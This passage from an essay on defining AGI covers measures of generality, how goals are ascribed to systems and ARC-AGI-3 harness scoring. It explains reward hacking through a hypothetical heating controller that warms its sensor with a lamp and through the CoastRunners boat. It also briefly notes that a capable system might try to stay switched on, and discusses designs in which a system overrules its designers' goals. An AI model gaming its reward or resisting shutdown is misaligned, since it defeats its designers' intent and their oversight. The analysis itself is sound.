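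They don't think using the human level as the standard solves this. The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses, and it favors the tasks and places that suit humans. Most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Judging people by those failures would be as unfair as judging a language model by what its server can do in a desert without electricity.

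Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange*. A strange intelligence may far outperform people at some tasks and make mistakes at others that hardly any person would make. For example, an image classifier can mislabel a picture that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken the mislabeling as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

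Neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ score is enough to tell whether a system has general intelligence. The measure of generality based on difficulty penalises failures on easy problems, so if "easy" means easy for people, it will make a strange intelligence look less general than it is. Measuring difficulty independently of human performance, for example by description length, reduces this bias.

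Chilson and Schwitzgebel still say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A chess program beats people at chess, but almost any reasonable weighting of domains would rank people as more general. This suggests that we can put some trust in a ranking that holds under most reasonable weightings, even if there is no single correct scale.

### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

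LeCun would keep "intelligence" and drop "general", but Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose nearly the reverse. They say tests of AI intelligence rest on three assumptions: generality (a system should do well at many tasks), stability (a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters) and realism (success comes from a real underlying property called intelligence). They think evaluators need only generality. As evidence, they show that the models that score best on ARC-AGI puzzles are not always the ones whose answers people prefer or the ones that do best at practical tasks such as answering questions.

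They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The stability engineer trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and can't find one that works. The generality engineer trains a robot on all three, and it succeeds. But this robot has already practised polo, so its success is weak evidence of transfer. A fairer test would give all the robots a fourth sport.

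Their measure of generality has a problem too. They first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, then point out that an average can't distinguish a system that fails easy tasks from one that fails hard ones. To fix this they use 1/S, like Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but calculate the spread S differently:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is again the share of problems solved at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the solved problems. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and another solves everything up to difficulty 2. In the original formula both have a spread of zero, so they are equally general for their capability. In this version the spreads are about 3.2 and 0.8, which makes the weaker agent about four times as general. The case for measuring generality doesn't depend on this version, but using it would reward systems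 for failing harder problems.

### How much of the dispute is about a word?

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system general and to using human intelligence as the benchmark.

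SAI is therefore a definition by adaptation, much like the composite one based on feedback and transfer. Both would rank Apprentice, which learns quickly, above Archive, which knows 1,000 tasks but can't learn. LeCun seems to share this emphasis. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that in 2026 he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noted that LeCun denies AGI but expects machines to surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". Most people would call that AGI. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* reports that LeCun also objects to using "general" to mean "human level", an objection many supporters of AGI, including Goertzel, would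 share.

Apart from the word "general", SAI also differs from the composite definition of AGI in requiring much higher performance. Apprentice, which learns to work as well as a typical skilled adult, comes close to meeting that definition but falls short of SAI. Human ability is still the benchmark here, even though Goldfeder and colleagues want to stop using it as one.

The scope of SAI is also unclear. The formal definition covers any task humans can do, but the paper's abstract includes only important ones. A machine that could learn every profession but not how to juggle would fail the first version and might pass the second. Outside the human domain, only tasks with "utility" count. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define that term, but mention economic value and social agreement as options. Economic value might exclude a cure for a rare disease among the very poor, while social agreement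 would probably include it. The composite definition doesn't require utility, so it can count learning in domains that nobody yet considers useful.

The largest difference may be whether SAI has to be one system. In Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Eric Siegel reads the proposal as a return to narrow AI that tackles one task at a time. The paper partly supports him, since it recommends building the strongest specialists and having engineers coordinate them. But the paper defines SAI as something that adapts. A single system that could turn itself into a specialist for each new task would meet both the SAI definition and the composite one if it became good enough. If engineers had to build each specialist, the AI industry as a whole might be superhuman and adaptable even though no single machine was both.

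## Who decides which outcomes are better

The composite definition of AGI requires a system to reach better outcomes but does not specify who ranks them, much as SAI leaves "utility" undefined. This hardly matters for dinner or chess, since nearly everyone agrees that a burnt meal or a lost game is worse. It matters more for a ball in a valley and a thermostat, two of the simplest things that might be said to have goals.

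### A ball and a thermostat

A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley rolls to the bottom, and if someone pushes it partway back up, it rolls down again. *The ground of optimization*, an online essay, counts this as a weak form of optimization because the ball ends up in the same place from many starting points and despite disturbances. But if someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops against it, like James's iron filings. A capable robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

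Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, exclude the ball for another reason. The ball is in equilibrium at the bottom and stays there without using energy, whereas a system has to keep using energy to reach or hold a goal. A warm room in winter fits this description because heat constantly leaks out. They also contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind.

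A thermostat uses feedback when it keeps the boiler on for longer because an open window has cooled the room. But it can only switch the boiler on or off, and can't look for another option. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that it is an agent, partly because it senses the effect of its own switching but can't revise how it responds. *Discovering Agents* (2022) tests for agency by whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. If an electrician connected the thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, it would leave the cooler on as the room got colder, so it is not an agent by this test. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler.

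The thermostat navigates, just barely, if choosing moves by feedback is enough, but neither it nor the ball does if navigation requires finding a new route when the usual one is blocked. The computer scientist John McCarthy favoured including cases like the thermostat. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had one member, but a theory of numbers still has to include one.

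The thermostat also has a dial, and when someone turns it from 20 degrees to 23, the same mechanism brings the room to a different temperature. Levin points out that a person controlling a circuit like this has to know how to change its set point but not how the circuit will reach it. The ball has no dial, so someone would have to reshape the valley to send it somewhere else. It is less clear whether 20 degrees is the thermostat's own goal, a useful description of its behaviour, or only the goal of whoever turned the dial.

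### Goals of a system's own

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that a system has goals of its own only if something is at stake for it. A living cell must constantly rebuild itself or it falls apart, so some outcomes are worse for it whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat has nothing comparable at stake when the room gets cold. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly bases goal-directedness on a system's tendency to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to keep existing.

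This view is attractive because nobody has to choose how outcomes are ranked. It also helps explain how a creature picks out what matters from all the details around it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that something can be relevant to a system only if some things are good or bad for that system.

However, judging outcomes by survival leaves most of them unranked and ranks some wrongly. Kasparov's survival did not depend on beating Deep Blue, and a firefighter risks her life by entering a burning house. Busseniers and colleagues treat survival and reproduction as the implicit goal of evolved systems, but they accept that some goals are independent of survival or go against it.

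Jaeger and colleagues also conclude that machines can only have purposes imposed from outside. If so, defining intelligence as requiring goals of one's own would exclude machines by definition, which Wang's first requirement for a definition forbids. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) agrees that intelligence needs a ranking of good and bad, but denies that the ranking must come from a living body. Even if all existing intelligent agents are organisms, it doesn't follow that an intelligent agent has to be one.

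*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests giving machines "core directives", such as securing their energy supply, from which more specific goals would follow. This would not satisfy Jaeger and colleagues, because an engineer would have chosen the directives.

### Goals that an observer ascribes

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, defines a goal-seeking system in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) as one that is more usefully understood in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. For Sutton, whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on how an observer looks at it. For example, a resident can best understand a thermostat as trying to keep the house at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its wiring.

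Sutton took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires.

Dennett argues that attributing a desire to a lectern adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put. This is his reply to the objection that the strategy works for everything, since even a lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is.

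Dennett also considers Martians so good at physics that they could predict every movement a person makes without mentioning beliefs or desires. They might foresee how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares. But they would miss that countless other movements, or another broker, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. This pattern is real even if some observers don't need it. Dennett concludes that people are free to choose whether to predict behavior from beliefs and desires, but how well that strategy works is an objective fact.

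Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour: a goal it pursues, or a mechanical rule that links what it senses to what it does. If both start out equally likely, then

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the goal explanations together give to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the mechanical ones give to it. If G is 1 in 1,000 and D is 1 in 9,000, the system is an agent with a probability of 90%.

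They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A mechanical rule told the triangle what to do for each of 24 combinations of its last move and the square in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Some paths fitted a goal better, and others fitted a mechanical rule better.

The approach also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. The mechanical description, "start heating if it's too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near 20 degrees". A network from the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than the mechanical one, which is a huge list of numbers.

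The main difficulty is that many goals fit the same behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Any behaviour is consistent with a system to which every outcome is equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse heading for some cheese, which might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score for it reflects only how well a model fits the system. Dennett could accept the second point, since he regards that fit as an objective fact.

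This is a serious problem for a definition based on unfamiliar conditions. All of the mouse's possible goals would lead it along the same path in the familiar maze, but they would lead to different behaviour if someone replaced the cheese with bread. A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* argues that predicting behaviour in new conditions requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

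Defining a system's goal by its behaviour also risks circularity. Busseniers and colleagues adopt the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Taken literally, this would make every system a perfect navigator, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. An observer can avoid this by inferring the goal from one set of behaviours and judging success on another.

### Goals that a tester assigns

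The third option is to fix the ranking before the test starts, as Legg and Hutter do with rewards in universal intelligence. Every system tested then faces the same ranking, so nobody can explain away a failure by saying that the system had a different goal. Sutton (2023) similarly describes goals as "maximizing an externally received number". Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, go further and hypothesise that abilities such as perception and learning can all be understood as serving to maximise reward.

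*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether a single number can represent every goal. A cook may want dinner to be both healthy and delicious without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other, but scoring the dinner with a single number requires such a rate.

Test-takers may also ignore the assigned goal. A rat that has just eaten may wander past the food at the end of a maze it knows perfectly, and its low score would reflect its lack of appetite, not its ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that helps with this problem. Testers first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions, then see how much of that ability it uses on the assigned task.

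The most important difficulty is that the number may not express what the tester wanted.

### A warm sensor in a cold room

McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn users not to put its control on a radiator. The control would "think" that the whole room was hot and turn the blanket down, leaving the bed too cold. The control responds to the temperature at its sensor, which is usually but not always a good guide to the temperature of the room.

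A learning system could exploit this gap. Suppose a heating controller earns one point for each hour that its sensor reads about 20 degrees and loses a tenth of a point for each kilowatt-hour it uses. It also controls the lamps, one of which is just below the sensor. After some trial and error, it turns off the boiler and leaves that lamp on, which keeps the sensor warm with less energy while the room gets colder.

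| Method | Energy per day | Score per day | Hours in which the room is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler | 120 kWh | 12 | 24 |
| 40-watt lamp | about 1 kWh | 23.9 | 0 |

The controller navigated very well by the ranking its designers gave it, since it used feedback to find a route nobody had shown it and almost doubled its score. But it did as badly as possible by the ranking they intended, while a less capable controller that never tried the lamp would have kept the room warm.

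Such shortcuts happen in practice. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The three views of goals describe the controller differently. For Jaeger and colleagues, neither a warm sensor nor a warm room is the controller's own goal. An observer who thought it wanted a warm room would have predicted its behaviour wrongly, and should now say it wants a warm sensor. A tester who assigned the score has to accept that the controller did what the score rewarded. Under the composite definition, "better outcomes" could mean a better score or a warmer room, so anyone who uses the lamp as evidence for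 or against the controller's intelligence has to say which they mean.

Better information narrows the gap. Dennett imagines giving a thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and the job of buying its own fuel. A simple thermostat's control could also regulate a water tank or a train's speed, but the enriched version would be hard to use for anything except heating rooms, and much harder to fool with a lamp. But if its score depended on how many shivering people it saw, it could still improve that score by making the room so unpleasant that everyone left.

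### Must a general intelligence choose its goals?

None of this requires the controller to question its goal. In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) says he thinks a general intelligence should be able to re-examine the goals and values it has been given, an ability he calls *normative generality*. He argues that a system that can revise its plans but not its goals is limited in what it can think about, and so isn't fully general. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* makes the related claim that a purposive system's own evaluations should regulate how its goals change.

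In practice, there may also be nobody to rank the outcomes in an unfamiliar domain. Someone who lands on an unexplored island, for example, has to decide what is worth doing there before she can do it well. Fields and Levin likewise place minds that can "set and reset" their goals at the complex end of their range, far from simple circuits that hold one state steady.

Sutton says in an interview published by AIhub that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Such a system needs a goal but doesn't have to choose it. He expects an agent to set subproblems for itself, as a traveller decides to learn some Spanish before a trip to Peru. But choosing such steps is an ordinary part of pursuing a given goal.

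Revising the end itself is harder to explain. A system can discover by ordinary reasoning that a goal is incoherent or rests on a false belief, but to reject a goal as unworthy, which Geudens also asks for, it needs some other value to judge by. If its designers supplied that value, the system is still relying on a ranking it was given. If the value came from nowhere, it is hard to see why adopting it would be a sign of intelligence. People face the same problem, and they mostly revise some of their values in light of others. This ability is useful, but a doctor who never doubts that she should cure her patients doesn't seem less intelligent for it.

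Most definitions don't require a system to choose its final goals.

| Definition | Who ranks the outcomes | Must the system choose or revise goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Search efficiency (K) | the researcher | no |
| Universal intelligence | whoever sets the rewards | no |
| Chollet | whoever chooses and values the tasks | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | the examiners | no |
| Feedback and transfer | left open | no |
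| Bennett's artificial scientist | partly the system | yes, it sets its own priorities |
| Geudens | the system can overrule its designers | yes |

### Does intelligence lead to good goals?

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. A highly capable system could therefore pursue a trivial or harmful goal. It might also try to stay switched on because it can't achieve much when it is off, but survival would then be a means to the goal it was given. A machine that protects itself therefore need not have a goal of its own in Jaeger and colleagues' sense.

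One reason to doubt the thesis is that a system able to learn about anything might also learn about ethics. If some moral claims are true, a very intelligent system should be better than people at discovering them. But it might not pursue what it knows to be good. A swindler, for example, may understand kindness well and use that understanding to choose his victims.

Geudens wants an AGI to be able to recognise destructive or unworthy goals, but says humanity has not settled the basic questions of morality. Examiners could therefore test whether a system questions its goals, but they would have no agreed way to mark its answers.

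Definitions that are neutral about goals avoid this problem, but under them a system that quickly learns to commit fraud in twenty unfamiliar industries is just as general as one that learns to prevent it equally quickly. This fits how people talk about each other, since people don't assume that a swindler is unintelligent.

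## What counts as rebuilding a system for a task

The composite definition also leaves open what belongs to the system. It excludes any system that people have to rebuild for each task, but a language model's weights can't do a task without surrounding software, called a harness. The same weights may fail with one harness and succeed with another, so whether a model qualifies depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system.

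### From a sentence to a new design

Suppose a shipping firm wants a language model to fill in a new customs form. The firm's engineers could help the model in seven ways, listed here from the shallowest change to the deepest.

| Change | For the customs form |
|---|---|
| Instructions | "give all weights in kilograms" |
| Examples in context | ten completed forms, placed before the new one |
| Stored notes | a file recording that one port rejects abbreviations |
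| Tools | a program that looks up tariff codes |
| Harness | software that checks each form and sends back the errors |
| Fine-tuning | further training on 5,000 old forms |
| New architecture | a network designed for reading forms |

No line across this table separates what counts as rebuilding from what doesn't. An instruction to use kilograms takes a minute to write, and a new clerk would need it too. Ten pages on what to put in every box would contain most of the solution, and someone would have to write ten more for the next form. Ten completed forms would also help the clerk, but a colleague might spend an afternoon preparing them.

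Whether adding notes counts as rebuilding the system depends on who writes them. A model that records why a port returned a form is using feedback, but if a manager writes that note, the manager has done the learning. Tools differ in how widely they apply. A tariff-code program is useful for every shipment but for nothing outside customs, while a calculator is useful for almost any office work. Harnesses vary just as widely. Chollet and colleagues found that the refinement harnesses people had built around commercial models by late 2025 each served a single domain, though they expected general ones to follow.

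Even retraining can be a form of adaptation. In *test-time training*, a program adjusts its own weights to the few examples in each new puzzle before it answers. Programs using this method got the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions, and nobody had to modify them between puzzles. People usually design new architectures, but one design can serve many tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, solved 45% of the test puzzles in the first version of ARC, but it would be no use for an unrelated task such as processing customs forms.

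So the depth of a change matters less than who made it, how many tasks it serves and how much effort it took. One way to combine these questions is to ask how much human work the next task will need. If engineers spend 120 hours on a harness that then handles 60 different forms without changes, the work averages two hours per form, and the next form may need none. If every new form takes another 120 hours, they are rebuilding the system each time, even if they never change its weights.

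### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that allows almost none of these changes. It consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. AI models learn little more from their prompt than that they are playing a game and should win.

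The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to make preparation useless. They made the games without words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games too similar if each took 1,000 lines of code to solve but a single 1,000-line program could solve both.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

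The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and

level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 actions scores 25%. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first. The test ends a system's attempt at a level once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline.

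Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason or run calculations between moves for as long as it likes without losing points. The paper counts actions because this single measure would penalise blind trial and error and allow a direct comparison with people.

Of the four leading models tested at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored lowest, at 0.1%. These scores are for the *semi-private* set of 55 games, which the foundation keeps secret but has to send to AI companies' servers during tests. If every game had five levels, a system could score 0.5% by finishing the first level of about four games at the human pace and failing everything else.

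### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

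The paper takes this as evidence that a harness's success on games its builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. The example doesn't quite fit, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had. The harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to the other, and the zero on BP35 doesn't show whether the harness or the model caused the failure. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building AI agents, later reported 99.95% across 25 games with a harness that also keeps a searchable record, so this kind of memory seems compatible with solving any of the public games.

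The result does support the paper's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grids and use the controls. The model lacked something else, which a few researchers could supply from outside.

The foundation wants its official scores to exclude preparation for particular games and preparation for the format as a whole. As an extreme case of the first, it published a "harness" that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. ARC Prize also describes an agent, Reki, that came second in the competition's June round and was prepared for the format. When Reki has to guess where to click, hard-coded rules steer it towards small shapes in rare colours, because they look like buttons. These rules aren't specific to any one game, but they give Reki knowledge about ARC-AGI-3 that it didn't have to discover.

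The effect of the harness is clearest when the weights stay the same, as in these July 2026 scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Harness | Made for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | comparing all models | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's memory settings | all users of its programming interface | 38.3% |
| Schema | playing these games | 95.4% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduces Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. If Sol scored below 80 on a game, it played again with more reasoning, and the better score counted. The 95.4% therefore includes some gains from second attempts, whereas the human testers had only one attempt.

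Checking a theory against observations is useful beyond video games, so Schema may be more general than its purpose suggests. Running it unchanged on a different kind of problem would test this better than another score on ARC-AGI-3.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

OpenAI objected to how much information the standard harness discarded. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. OpenAI's two settings keep the private reasoning and replace old messages with a summary, a method called *compaction*.

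Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to every user. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

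When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a *provider adapter*, which uses OpenAI's own memory settings. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098. In an adapter run at the highest reasoning level, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet and his colleagues had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

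Other models soon followed. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives most of the later scores for the two harnesses.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter score for Fable 5.2 is inferred. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a single score of 97.72% without naming the harness, but its scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the adapter runs. The four models score almost the same with their own memory settings, but they are more than 30 points apart with the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads.

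### Is memory equipment or a skill?

On one reading of the gap, 99.9% is the fairer score because the standard harness handicaps the model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both keep it. Nobody changes the settings specifically for games. A person playing under the standard harness would forget her thoughts after every move and have to continue from her notes, a restriction the human testers did not face.

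On the other reading, part of the adapter's score should be credited to software that OpenAI's engineers built to manage memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit there probably came from a better record of the game.

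The standard harness also tests whether a model can choose what to write down and carry forward. A model that chose well could avoid most of the forgetting. Any sufficiently long job requires this ability, because no model can hold an unlimited record. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, says that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed, and introduces a feature that lets Astra keep its own notes during long coding projects. Examiners can also read the model's notes, but they can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

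The first reading of the no-rebuilding clause seems right, because the clause is about changes specific to a task, and OpenAI's settings are specific to a provider. The same adapter works for coding, conversation and 55 unfamiliar games, so using it doesn't rebuild Astra for each game. The standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model performs when it has to manage its own memory. Astra was much worse at this than at the games themselves, which matters to anyone who plans to give it a job lasting months.

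Neither harness deals with preparation during training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example from an older version of the test, in which the model received the puzzles as grids of digits. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by the colours that ARC assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC material in training, which an audit of the harness would not have revealed.

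A company could likewise train a model on thousands of imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI states that its two memory settings don't specifically target the benchmark, but that statement doesn't cover the model's training. Success in a different format is better evidence against narrow preparation. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends.

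### How large is a task?

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system ran an open model for nine hours on one graphics card. Its weights are not trained on the test games, and it learns each game only through its conversation record and its own files, where it stores confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Before the test, however, Frieder compressed the model to fit the card, trained a helper on records of the agent's play and, for one submission, used weights from reinforcement learning.

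Frieder rebuilt this system extensively for ARC-AGI-3 as a whole, but nobody rebuilt it for individual games, so whether it was rebuilt for a task depends on which of these counts as the task. The result shows that the system can learn new grid games by itself, but not that it can adapt across many domains without rebuilding. To show that, the same system would have to handle unrelated tasks, such as filling in customs forms or opening a stuck drawer.

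### When the system does the rebuilding

Examiners also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. Astra made a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It later added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols, and for checking its predictions against what it saw. Strands Agents, whose harness builds on PRO-LONG, counted 734 scripts that its agent wrote across 25 games, or about 29 per game.

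Astra wrote the patrol program after watching the guards move, so the program is evidence of adaptation. If an engineer had written it, it would be a clear example of task-specific rebuilding, and success would be weak evidence of Astra's generality. The composite definition therefore includes the words "without *people* rebuilding it". A system that rebuilds itself for each task is adapting as the definition requires, whether it changes a note, a program or its own weights.

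People still supplied the place to run code and the searchable record, but both are useful for many tasks. Supplying more can hurt performance. Tufa Labs, which won the competition's June round with a 27-billion-parameter model, found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised its own code. Faisal reports that Tufa later won the final with 72.56%.

Self-written tools make the action count harder to interpret. Once Astra has an accurate copy of a game's rules in code, it can test thousands of moves in the copy, none of which count as actions, and then make only the successful ones in the game. Astra had to work out the rules first, and people also imagine moves before they make them, so this isn't cheating. But a person without a computer can imagine only a few moves. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so PRO-LONG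 results reflect the model and its tools together.

Examiners could also test transfer directly by letting one copy of Astra keep its scripts from game to game and deleting another copy's scripts after each game. If the first copy needed fewer actions or less computing than the second on later games, it would have learned something from the earlier ones. If the two did equally well, Astra would be learning each game quickly but from scratch.

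It is harder to say who solved a problem when a system can ask people for help. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a game, hires a programmer online and solves the game with her code. Finding and briefing her took some ability, so the agent deserves some credit, as a manager would. But the programmer worked out the solution, so her hours should be counted as human help.

### The help that people get

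People also depend on outside help for their abilities. A strict rule against such help would exclude anyone who went to school, so it makes sense to apply the same standard to machines and people.

| Kind of help | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| General preparation | 12 years of school | training on a wide range of text |
| General equipment | glasses | a provider's memory settings |
| The learner's own work | notes she took | notes and scripts it wrote |
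| Preparation for one kind of test | a tutor who sets past papers | training on imitation games |
| The answer itself | a friend who whispers it | a replay of human moves |

An accountant who spent twelve years in school at 1,000 hours a year had 12,000 hours of teaching. We don't count this against her competence, because the same schooling also helps her read a map and follow a recipe. Under the composite definition, a model's broad training doesn't count against it either, although Chollet's formula does count the part that is relevant to the task.

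The tutor is the hardest case to classify. A student who passes after 30 hours of past papers has still learned the material, and most people would say the tutor taught her rather than rebuilt her. Fine-tuning on old customs forms is similar, since the model's own learning process produces part of the improvement. This is a reason to report how much task-specific preparation a system had instead of arguing over whether to call it rebuilding. The amount matters because two students who both pass are not equally adaptable if one needed 30 hours of tutoring and the other only read the question.

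It also matters who wrote the notes. A student who brings her brother's notes to an open-book exam may need skill to use them, but she hasn't done the work of choosing what to write, as she would have with her own. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, the models had a written record of their moves, while people had to rely on memory. But people kept their train of thought, which the standard harness took away from the models. Giving the human testers pencil and paper would be a simple way to make the comparison fairer.

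Costs are hard to compare for similar reasons. Astra's adapter run cost about $342 per game at OpenAI's retail price, which has to help pay for training the model. The human testers received about $13 for their time on each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that leaves out everything else a person needs to have a working, educated brain.

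### A fair way to report a score

A simple rule would settle most cases. Developers must stop changing the system, including its weights, harness, tools and standing instructions, before the examiners reveal the tasks. Any change people make after that, such as retraining by engineers, counts as rebuilding, while changes the system makes to itself, such as test-time training, count as adaptation and are allowed.

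Freezing a system doesn't prevent developers from preparing for a format they know in advance, so examiners should also include some tasks in unannounced formats. A harness full of advice about coloured grids would not help with a negotiation by email. The report should state who made each part of the system, which tasks they made it for and whether they had seen similar tasks.

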